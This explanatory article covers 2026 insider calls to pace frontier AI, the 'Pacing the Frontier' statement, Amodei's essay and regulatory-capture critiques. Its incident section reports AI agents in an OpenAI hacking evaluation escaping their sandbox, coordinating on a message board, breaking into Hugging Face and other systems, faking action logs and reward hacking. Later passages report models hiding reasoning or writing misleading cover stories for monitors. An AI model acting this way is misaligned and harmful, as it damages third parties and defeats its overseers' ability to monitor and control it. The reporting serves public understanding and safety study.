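# AI industry insiders' calls to slow frontier AI development, and the competitive pressure against slowing

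## What is frontier AI development, and why would the people doing it want it slowed?

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence at a given time, and frontier AI development is the work of building its successors. A frontier model can write software, analyze documents and, when run as an agent, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Only a few companies build such models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, Google, through Google DeepMind, and Meta. They compete with SpaceX, which owns xAI, and newer firms such as Thinking Machines. In 2026, many people who do this work, from engineers to chief executives, began saying publicly that it was going too fast or soon might be, and asking governments for the means to slow it.

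### What a frontier model takes to build

Engineers train a frontier model rather than writing it line by line. Software gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers, first using an enormous quantity of text and other data, then through trial and error on tasks that earn a reward, which is called reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes AI in *An Alien Mind* as "grown more than designed". He writes that large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them. He also holds that over several years AI improves mainly because companies train it on larger computers, and that whoever has those computers tends to find better algorithms.

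That makes compute (the chips, data centers and electricity that train and run AI models) the main expense. Anthropic signed agreements with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of new capacity and with Google and the chipmaker Broadcom for another five, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. When Anthropic filed its prospectus for a stock market listing in October 2026, it had raised about $141 billion from investors and committed to spend about $800 billion on compute, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's count in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

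Skilled researchers are the other scarce input, and they now use a lot of compute themselves. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August 2026 the company's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI output a day at public prices, and the heaviest users, the top tenth, were using more than $7,000 worth.

### Automated AI research

Most of that spending goes to AI agents that help build better AI. The research group Epoch AI divides the work into six phases: deciding what to try, designing the experiment, building the code and datasets, running the training, analyzing the results, and communicating them. Suppose a team suspects that a different mix of data would make a model better at mathematics. Someone has to decide that the idea deserves scarce chips, plan a fair test, write the code, train a small model, read the results, and persuade colleagues. If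 the idea works, the team uses it in the next large training run.

AI models first contributed to the middle of this sequence, by writing code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase that May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Models then began to run experiments. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make that code faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Claude Opus 4 averaged about threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. In another trial, on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours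 of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

The feedback arises because a better model writes more of the code and runs more of the experiments behind the next model, which then does the same for the one after. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic wrote in June that this had not happened and might never happen. In September OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which it said could do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. It also said it aimed to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

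Such figures measure activity better than progress. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in mid-2026 as in 2024, but the company calls that "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organization, and likewise cautioned that overall progress would probably lag behind such numbers. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, explains why. If automation speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole job speeds up by 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). If models do 80% of the work ten times faster, the whole job goes only about 3.6 times faster, and even if they did their share instantly, it would go only five times faster. Writing 80% of the code is also less than 80% of the work. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become the new bottleneck.

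A great deal therefore depends on the last fifth, where people choose directions and judge results. In June Anthropic still saw large gaps in Claude's judgment there, though they were narrowing. Its staff collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and they asked models to suggest a better next step. A second model, which could see how the session ended, rated the AI's suggestion above the researcher's move 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best of April 2026. When the researcher's move had been strong, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time.

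By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), was describing acceleration as already under way. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and that the process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. Pachocki gives a specific reason to worry about control. OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, and he reports that this method is becoming less dependable as models do more without writing anything down. Neither company has stopped using AI to build AI. Pachocki says OpenAI steers its research toward recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, and Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making the same goal the core of its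 business plan.

Amodei says he did not want a slowdown when campaigners proposed a pause in 2023 because he thought the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He now believes that an extra year or two spent studying models that can deceive and attack would greatly reduce the risk. An event at a competitor also helped change his mind.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

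In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, under weaker safeguards than it applies to public products. In the test, ExploitGym, models try to find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet. Instead, agents found ways to leave messages for one another, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also got into an application on the cloud platform Modal and took over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Nobody had told them to do this, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

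OpenAI was slow to notice that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack peaked between July 11 and 13, and Hugging Face disclosed a breach on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An internal alarm went off on July 19, and OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on July 20. One of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not understand what that meant.

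OpenAI then let in unpaid outside investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. Ryan Greenblatt (2026) summarizes their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents had used the improvised message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce answers to the test, so early news reports that they were stealing the answers were wrong. Most of the attackers wanted information about the automated scorer, which, according to their logged reasoning, might reject an answer reached by cheating. More than 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of the agent's own actions, but the investigators rarely saw signs that the agents intended to deceive people rather than the scorer. The attack was pointless because OpenAI's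 version of the scorer did not make the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

OpenAI's explanation starts with reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its trainers did not intend. Its staff found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more frequent during an earlier training run, and that the training had reinforced them. The difficulty of the problems also mattered. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, and those made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. The agents most involved had very large reasoning budgets and seldom gave up.

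Amodei rejects the view that all this reflects only one company's carelessness, and says that milder incidents of the same type have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Researchers told Axios that security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents improve (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). OpenAI does concede that its monitoring fell short, and readers of an essay by one of the investigators asked why the test machines had any connection to the internet. The METR and Redwood inquiry cannot settle how much difference better security would have made, because its terms excluded OpenAI's safeguards and nearly everything outside the week of July 7 to 13.

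The incident alarmed insiders mostly because a stronger model might behave the same way. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with no worse motives could take over computers across the internet. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), by the investigator Ajeya Cotra, goes further. Speaking for herself, Cotra judged the incident to be more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover, and doubted that the next warning would be so easy to see. "Halfway" is her impression rather than a measured result, and nothing in the transcripts tests either forecast. The transcripts do show that existing models will cooperate on a large scale, for days, toward goals nobody gave them.

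### Delay, pause, pacing and ban

People who want AI "slowed" may mean quite different measures. Delaying a release keeps a finished model from the public while the company keeps using it and training the next one. In 2026, US officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of its model GPT-5.6, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Delaying a release would not have helped prevent the July attack, because the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

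A pause is a temporary stop to specified activities, such as training or evaluating the strongest models, and its effect depends heavily on which activities it covers. After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy, while some other research continued. The attack took place during an evaluation, so a pause in July that covered only training would not have covered it. Anthropic says a credible pause needs a stated trigger, a stated condition for ending it, and someone to decide when each has been met.

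Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping. In Amodei's version, training continues, but companies get time to make each model safe and outside evaluators confirm that they have. Pacing the whole frontier requires every leading developer to accept the limit, and *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by AI company employees, asks the US government to help develop the tools for that. It does not ask for an immediate slowdown, although the headline of ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) could give that impression.

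A ban prohibits a class of systems for everyone, with no set end date. A law against any AI that builds its successor without human approval would be an example. The July statement contains no request for a ban. Amodei comes closest when he writes that recursive self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all".

### Kinds of insider

The insiders behind these calls are current and former employees, scientists and executives of frontier companies, and they have different things to lose. Ordinary staff are the largest group. On July 28 akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, saved a copy of the statement's list of signers. It has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous, and includes research scientists and software engineers but also recruiters and an account executive. Staff can lose their jobs by speaking out, and many own shares whose value depends on their company's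 growth. In February 2026 Anthropic offered employees the chance to sell $5 billion to $6 billion of stock, according to the research firm Sacra.

Chief scientists such as Pachocki, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Shengjia Zhao of Meta see unreleased results and help decide what their companies attempt next. Their warnings are therefore based on better evidence than most, and are about work they direct themselves.

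A chief executive can order a slowdown, at least within their own company, but is also responsible for investors' money and the compute bills. Amodei signed the statement. Sam Altman of OpenAI told reporters that he had discussed the need to pace development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an international body to set standards for new models.

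People who have left a company no longer answer to its managers, but it may still have influence over them. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, the South China Morning Post reported in *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Former employees can also hold shares, and Anthropic's February share sale was open to them. Others leave to build frontier AI elsewhere. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who signed the July statement, is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, so a limit on every frontier company would also apply to his current employer.

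## What exactly have insiders asked for?

Schulman signed *Pacing the Frontier* along with more than a thousand employees of companies that compete with his. The statement, published on July 28, 2026, is seven sentences long and contains one request. Its wording matters because journalists and critics interpreted it quite differently.

### The July statement, clause by clause

The signers say that AI could bring "a dramatically better future", but that nothing guarantees it. They write that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". Nobody can easily predict how much this would speed up AI progress, and the signers see "a real risk" that AI would improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They are cautious, reporting only what the companies believe about automation and giving no date or probability for the danger. The policy researcher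 Tim Fist pointed out that they also offer no evidence that would convince a lawmaker. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, accepts Fist's point but thinks it would have been a serious mistake to put evidence or detailed policies in the letter itself.

According to the fourth sentence, industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. "May" and "option" both soften the claim. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, objected to the softness in a reply that Mowshowitz reprints. Soares argued that an ordinary reader could take "emerging risks" to mean test models breaking into another company, while a signer may be thinking of machines that displace humanity.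 He would have asked for the option to *stop* before automated research runs out of control. Mowshowitz prefers that version but believes the organizers would have lost a lot of signatures by using the word "stop".

The signers then admit that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that ...". Some signers set the pace at their own companies, and this pressure is their explanation for addressing a government instead of ordering a slowdown themselves. They say countries face the same pressure, which explains why they want an international effort and not just an American law.

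The sixth sentence is about the missing "technical and governance tools" for pacing the whole frontier. The signers give no examples. A technical tool might be a way to check from outside whether a data center is training a new model, and a governance tool might be a treaty, or an agency with the authority to set a limit.

The signers make their request only after this, asking the US government to "support an international effort" to develop those tools. They describe the effort as building on existing work to monitor the release of frontier models. Soares read this phrase as an attempt to pretend that somebody has the situation under control. Mowshowitz read it as a pitch to the White House, which is more likely to extend an existing policy than to adopt a new one. Mowshowitz's reading seems better, given whom the signers were addressing.

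The government could grant the whole request without delaying any company's model training. The request also covers only "automated AI development", which leaves out most of what the public knows as AI, such as self-driving cars and chatbots already on sale.

"It is not a call to stop," wrote Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and Nolan told readers that the signers were not asking any company to slow down at the moment. Other outlets reported a stronger request than the text makes. A CNN story published by 6abc, a Philadelphia television station, opened by saying that senior staff were urging the government to slow AI development. The headline of Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* (2026) made the same claim, although the article correctly described tools for use "if necessary". Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI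 Policy Network, had talked to many of the signers and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, quotes Daniel Eth, who writes about AI safety, comparing a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine to a car that is already going 65 miles an hour.

Even the option to slow down can worry people who would never want it used. Mowshowitz reports that many critics see "international tyranny" in any groundwork for an agreement. One OpenAI employee who signed the statement, known online as viemccoy, promised followers to fight any "bureaucratic hell" of approvals that nobody could ever obtain. The disagreement is partly over whether governments would leave such tools unused until they were needed, and nothing in the statement would stop a government from using them early.

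### Who signed, and who endorsed it

Published counts differ because people kept signing. Stan reported 1,134 names at launch, and Mowshowitz reported 1,224 a day later. The letter had 1,324 on August 2, according to the software developer Simon Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

Those are small fractions of the companies' staff. On the evening of the launch, the researcher Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reproduces, compared the names on the site with LinkedIn's employee count for each company. He got 546 of 5,567 at Anthropic (9.8%), 350 of 10,473 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 of 10,219 at Google and Google DeepMind (1.9%), or about 4% of the three together. These figures are rough, because Trask searched the page for company names and LinkedIn profiles are not an exact count of employees. Employees who had not signed by the first evening may have disagreed, been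 afraid to sign, or not yet heard of it. Anthropic has the smallest staff of the three but supplied nearly half the names, so the total is a poor guide to opinion across the industry.

Support was much stronger among senior figures. Besides Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the signers included Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer; Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now works at Safe Superintelligence, also signed. Mowshowitz's list of prominent signers does not include Altman or Hassabis, and he described SpaceX, including its xAI staff, as "conspicuously missing".

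That same day, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued instead that "personal superintelligence", available to nearly everyone, would protect against a future in which a handful of companies and governments control AI, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Meta's chief scientist had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but the company declined to comment on it. Google had not replied when 6abc published the CNN story.

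OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, but in different terms. OpenAI wrote that "at some point" AI development might accelerate so much that the world would have to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Axios reported that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording. In its endorsement, Anthropic pointed to its own research on recursive self-improvement. In a comment to CNN, carried by 6abc, it said the tools should include "the ability to slow" frontier development, a phrase that appears in neither the statement's request nor OpenAI's endorsement.

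OpenAI also signed a letter defending open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Microsoft had organized the letter four days before the launch. Willison noticed that Anthropic did not sign it. A company can consistently support both documents, since the Microsoft letter opposes limits on open models now and *Pacing the Frontier* asks for no limits yet. The two positions would be harder to reconcile if the time for pacing came, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

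### What the signers said for themselves

Dozens of the people who signed the seven-sentence statement added personal comments, which show how much their views differ. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the world is "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", which he compared to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" to survive. Schulman wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms", and that he would like the companies to start designing them voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

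Gao thinks a slowdown is necessary, while Schulman thinks one might be and cares about what the signers learn about one another. A shared opinion becomes common knowledge when each person also knows that the others share it. An engineer at Google who privately favors slower progress cannot count on OpenAI's engineers to go along with a slowdown until they say publicly that they would.

Other comments fall between these two, and some go beyond them. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that people might urgently want a coordinated slowdown in the near future, "or an indefinite ban on AI development". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether or when slowing down would be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for it. Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, wanted to begin with more openness at home about training, companies' internal use of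 models and their pace of progress, because the public needs this information to make decisions. A signature on *Pacing the Frontier* is therefore good evidence that someone wants the preparations made, but weak evidence that they want anything more.

### Earlier appeals

An earlier appeal was more specific than the 2026 statement. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio were among those who signed. The letter called for the pause to begin immediately and for governments to impose it if companies would not act. It gave a capability threshold, a length of time and a start date, all of which *Pacing the Frontier* leaves out. But the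 leaders of the companies it was meant to stop did not sign it, and none of those companies paused.

In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did sign a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It was published by the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, and proposed no measures. The signers of July 2026 made a definite request but did not mention extinction.

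Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* came between the two, on June 4, 2026. Axios described it as the first explicit call by a frontier company for a globally coordinated way to pause. Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, wrote it, according to Quartz (2026). They argued that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work at the frontier, so that society and alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, could keep up. They said a pause would require several well-funded companies at or near the frontier, "in multiple countries", to "agree to stop under the same conditions" (Fortune, 2026). It would also have to be verifiable, as The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reported.

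The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) disputed the premise. The group had already published research against the idea that AI systems improving their own software would end in an autonomous, all-powerful machine. But Clark and Favaro could justify preparing for that outcome even if it was unlikely. Their case for an option depends on how bad a loss of control would be and on what must be given up to keep the option available. A reader who thinks such a loss is impossible has no reason to give up anything for it.

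### Amodei's September essay

Three months later, on September 12, the same company's chief executive, Amodei, called for an immediate slowdown, not just the option to slow down. He wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of AI models, citing the recent acceleration of AI research by AI and the attack on Hugging Face.

Days earlier, Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, 2026). Coxon also wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Amodei's language is much milder. He says that progress "will still seem fast" and that building AI too slowly also does harm, because people die of diseases it might help cure. He writes that his own father died of a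 disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later.

Amodei wants pacing in 2026 but rejected a pause in 2023. He says the question for supporters of a pause was always "what would you do with the extra time?" Some answered in 2023 that researchers could use it to work on aligning the models they already had. Amodei thinks researchers could have learned too little from those models, which could not act coherently in the world and were hardly capable of serious deception, cheating or hacking. He compares studying them for alignment to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria".

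Current models do misbehave in those ways, which makes them, in his words, "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He says researchers would use the time to study models that can deceive and attack but cannot yet do catastrophic damage, and so learn what makes an AI system go wrong and how to build one that does not. The argument implies that a slowdown would teach researchers little if it came before models could misbehave in these ways, and would come too late once they could do catastrophic damage. A slowdown would also give the public more time to decide how it wants companies to use AI.

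The first half of this is persuasive. The transcripts of the July attack alone gave investigators material that nobody could have collected in 2023. It is much less certain that an extra year or two would be enough. Amodei expects it to "greatly reduce" the risk, but that is a judgment about research nobody has done yet. Mowshowitz offers some support for it by quoting a person named only as Nick, who used to think slowing down was pointless. Nick had been shocked by how much AI agents were speeding up the best alignment researchers, and now thought that even six months "might decide how this goes". An Anthropic trial in which Claude agents far outdid two researchers on a problem of AI supervision also supports Amodei's view. But the same agents also speed up work on capabilities, so they make the extra time more valuable only if companies spend it on safety.

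Amodei's account of his earlier opposition is also incomplete. In an interview before the essay, he had called stopping the technology "not possible" because geopolitical adversaries would carry on and trillions of dollars of capital stood against it. Both obstacles remained in September, and his plan tries to work around them in three steps: outside evaluators inside Anthropic, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. In November, Amodei (2026) followed this with principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

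### What the other chief executives agreed to

Musk, Altman and Hassabis all responded within nine hours. Their statements varied more than Berkowitz (2026) suggested by concluding, in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed slower development.

Musk responded first, about an hour after the essay appeared, with "Dario is right". Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that he also called advanced AI a greater danger to humanity than nuclear weapons. He made no commitment on behalf of his own company. Berkowitz writes that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. That is true of the July statement, as far as anyone has reported, but Musk did sign the 2023 pause letter.

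Altman followed at 12:30 p.m. He agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised outside evaluators the same kind of access at OpenAI that Amodei had offered at Anthropic, The Times of Israel reported. In an interview released that day, he also said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. He told employees that the company was considering slowing development, Gibson reported, and OpenAI had just delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards. However, considering a slowdown does not commit the company to one, and research on the next model can continue at the same pace while a launch is delayed.

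Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" and that the details "need working through". He endorsed a direction but left himself free to object to any particular limit. Of the three, only Altman promised to do anything, which was to let outsiders watch. Berkowitz wondered whether the four agreed on what "slow" means.

The July signers had petitioned the US government. President Trump was asked the next day whether the industry should slow down or face more regulation. He said "we could put guardrails" but complained that "very negative forces" were raising fears of things that would not happen, The Times of Israel reported.

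| Appeal | Who asks | Whom it would bind | What it would limit | Now or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Researchers, entrepreneurs and campaigners, mostly outside the leading companies | All AI laboratories | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Now, for at least six months |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Scientists and chief executives, including Altman, Amodei and Hassabis | Nobody | Nothing specific | No timetable |
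| Anthropic's call, June 4, 2026 | One company | Leading developers in several countries | Frontier development, by slowing or a temporary pause | Later, if needed |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 28, 2026 | 1,324 employees by August 2 | Nobody at first; eventually every frontier developer | The pace of automated AI development | Tools now, limits later if needed |
| Amodei's essay, September 12, 2026 | One chief executive | Anthropic first, then other companies in democracies, then other countries if possible | The rate at which capabilities improve | Now, in steps |

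### Staff who doubt that the strongest models can be released

By late autumn, many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed that their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which Axios published on November 24. The report draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They described models far more powerful than anything on sale and difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. An Anthropic mathematician had used one such model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

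They worried most about reward hacking, which more capable models are better at, and about chain-of-thought monitoring becoming less reliable. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people checking it.

Mills's sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean a large share of the research staff or a vocal minority. But named people had been saying similar things. In September the head of alignment at Anthropic wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Altman called Pachocki's proposal for industry-wide limits the most important thing OpenAI had published in some time. The companies did not dispute the report in the replies Mills quotes. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

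The employees disagreed on a remedy. Some thought researchers could solve the control problem, some wanted to keep the strongest models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Keeping a model in-house would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but the company could still use it to build its successor, a process the July signers wanted to be able to pace. It also would not prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow time for better security.

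## Do insiders' interests discredit their calls for limits?

The employees who told Axios that their companies' strongest models were too dangerous to release are paid by those companies and often hold shares that have risen enormously in value. The same is true of many signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*. Critics on the left and the right have concluded that the warnings are a business strategy, although they disagree about what the strategy is.

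### Rules that protect the firms they bind

Regulatory capture happens when a rule ends up serving the firms it ought to restrain, usually because smaller competitors can't afford to comply. If complying with a licensing law takes fifty lawyers and engineers, a company with 5,000 employees will survive and a company with 60 will close. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, accuses Amodei of seeking this result. The charge, as Kahn (2026) explains it in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, is that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, which would get rid of startups and open-source competitors. Sacks says Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while he thinks it is "too powerful to centralize".

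Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made a related case two days before the July statement appeared. In the podcast episode *The Fight Over Open Source AI* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), he defended open models as critical for security, innovation and competition, and discussed what would happen if a handful of frontier companies dominated the field. Open-weight models limit what those companies can charge, because a customer who finds Claude too expensive can download an open model instead. A law against publishing strong models would remove that limit.

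The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow shares little of Sacks's politics but makes the accusation in more detail. *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* (Doctorow, 2026) argues that switching costs for chatbots are close to zero, meaning customers lose almost nothing by moving to a competitor. After one major update to Claude, he writes, OpenAI's best customers moved to Anthropic almost overnight, and makers of AI gadgets told him at a trade show that they could change suppliers with a click. A company that has spent billions on a model therefore never gets a lasting chance to profit from it, because a rival's next model takes the customers away. The companies would all be better off if they agreed to stop competing, but antitrust law forbids such an agreement, and Chinese open-weight models, which Doctorow puts only four months behind, would catch up. A government that believed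 superintelligence threatened humanity could solve both problems by permitting the agreement and banning the Chinese models.

Doctorow supports this with older cases, including a secret agreement among large technology companies not to recruit one another's engineers. Those cases show that such companies will collude when they can, though not that they are doing so here. He also believes that AI companies lose money on every new customer, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's accounts. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million on third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, after an operating profit the quarter before. Revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, so a company that lost money on every new customer would have lost far more. These figures don't undermine Doctorow's point about switching costs, since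 profitable companies would also rather not compete.

Amodei replied to Sacks in August that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage. He said many of the rules it supports exempt companies whose revenue or training spending is below a threshold, and that he wants to leave room for open-weight models. This is a good answer for startups that aren't building frontier models, but a worse one for a startup that is trying to, because it would cross the threshold just as it became a serious competitor to Anthropic.

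Costs also differ among the companies above the threshold. When Amodei proposed legislation on November 30, he pointed out that Anthropic had already adopted some of the measures voluntarily (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). This is some evidence that he is sincere, but it also means that a law would impose new costs mainly on Anthropic's rivals.

Kahn accepts that large firms find rules easier to follow, but thinks the public can still gain from them. Restaurant chains cope with food safety law better than family businesses do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and safer food. The comparison is somewhat too favorable to AI regulation, because only a few companies build frontier models and the loss of even one would matter. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust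 exemption "a ruse", but also propose a way to structure safety talks. People who distrust the companies' motives can still support such talks if someone other than the companies sets the terms.

The critics have interests too. Horowitz and his partner Marc Andreessen say they speak for "little tech", but Masnick pointed out on the technology site Techdirt in June 2026 that Andreessen has sat on Meta's board for years. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, is harder to dismiss as self-interested. He invested in Anthropic and says he is proud of it, but he warned that the safety rules Anthropic and OpenAI want could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*. His Anthropic shares would presumably gain from an oligopoly, although his other technology investments might not.

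Companies that want to capture regulators do not usually ask for more regulation. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied how AI companies and governments bring about regulatory capture, and found that the most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. Sacks came close to using all three when he warned that an AI agency would hobble the technology sector, "create long queues" and handicap the United States against China. A company could still seek capture by asking for strict rules, but arguments against regulation have a longer record of being used for that purpose.

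### Fear as advertising

When a company warns that its product could take over the world, it also advertises how powerful the product is. Trent (2026) writes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Anthropic already has a marketing department: "It is called 'existential risk.'" Doctorow uses the word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats a seller's claims about what a product can do and adds that this is bad. In *The AI distraction machine*, Mulgan (2026) explains why the talk of danger never seems to lead to laws. He argues that executives have to stress AI's power to raise capital, but doing so will lead people to ask why private companies should control something so powerful. In his account, executives respond by funding harmless things, such as ethics centers at universities, and by offering work on model safety as a substitute for legislation.

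Sacks accuses Anthropic of trying to get strict rules passed, while Mulgan accuses industry leaders of preventing them, giving Zuckerberg, Hassabis and Musk as examples. The two accusations cannot both be true of the same company, though each may be true of different ones.

*犬猿の仲が急接近、AI大手がそろって「減速」訴える不自然さ*, an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition about the rivals' sudden agreement, raises damage control as another possible motive. It attributes the hacking incidents to badly trained models rather than excessively clever ones, and a company would certainly prefer the public to think its product is too strong rather than defective. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face had both problems, since reward hacking is a training defect and only skilled agents could have turned it into a break-in.

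The advertising theory is weakest at explaining what some insiders say. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Claiming that a product may become godlike might attract investors, but admitting that the company does not know how to make it obey is a strange way to win over businesses that are deciding whether to give it access to their files. The investor Gavin Baker, whose podcast remarks began the August argument, complained that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI and increasing opposition to data centers. If Baker is right, the warnings hurt the industry they are supposed to promote. Amodei blames the public's distrust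 mainly on the industry's failure to deliver the benefits it promised.

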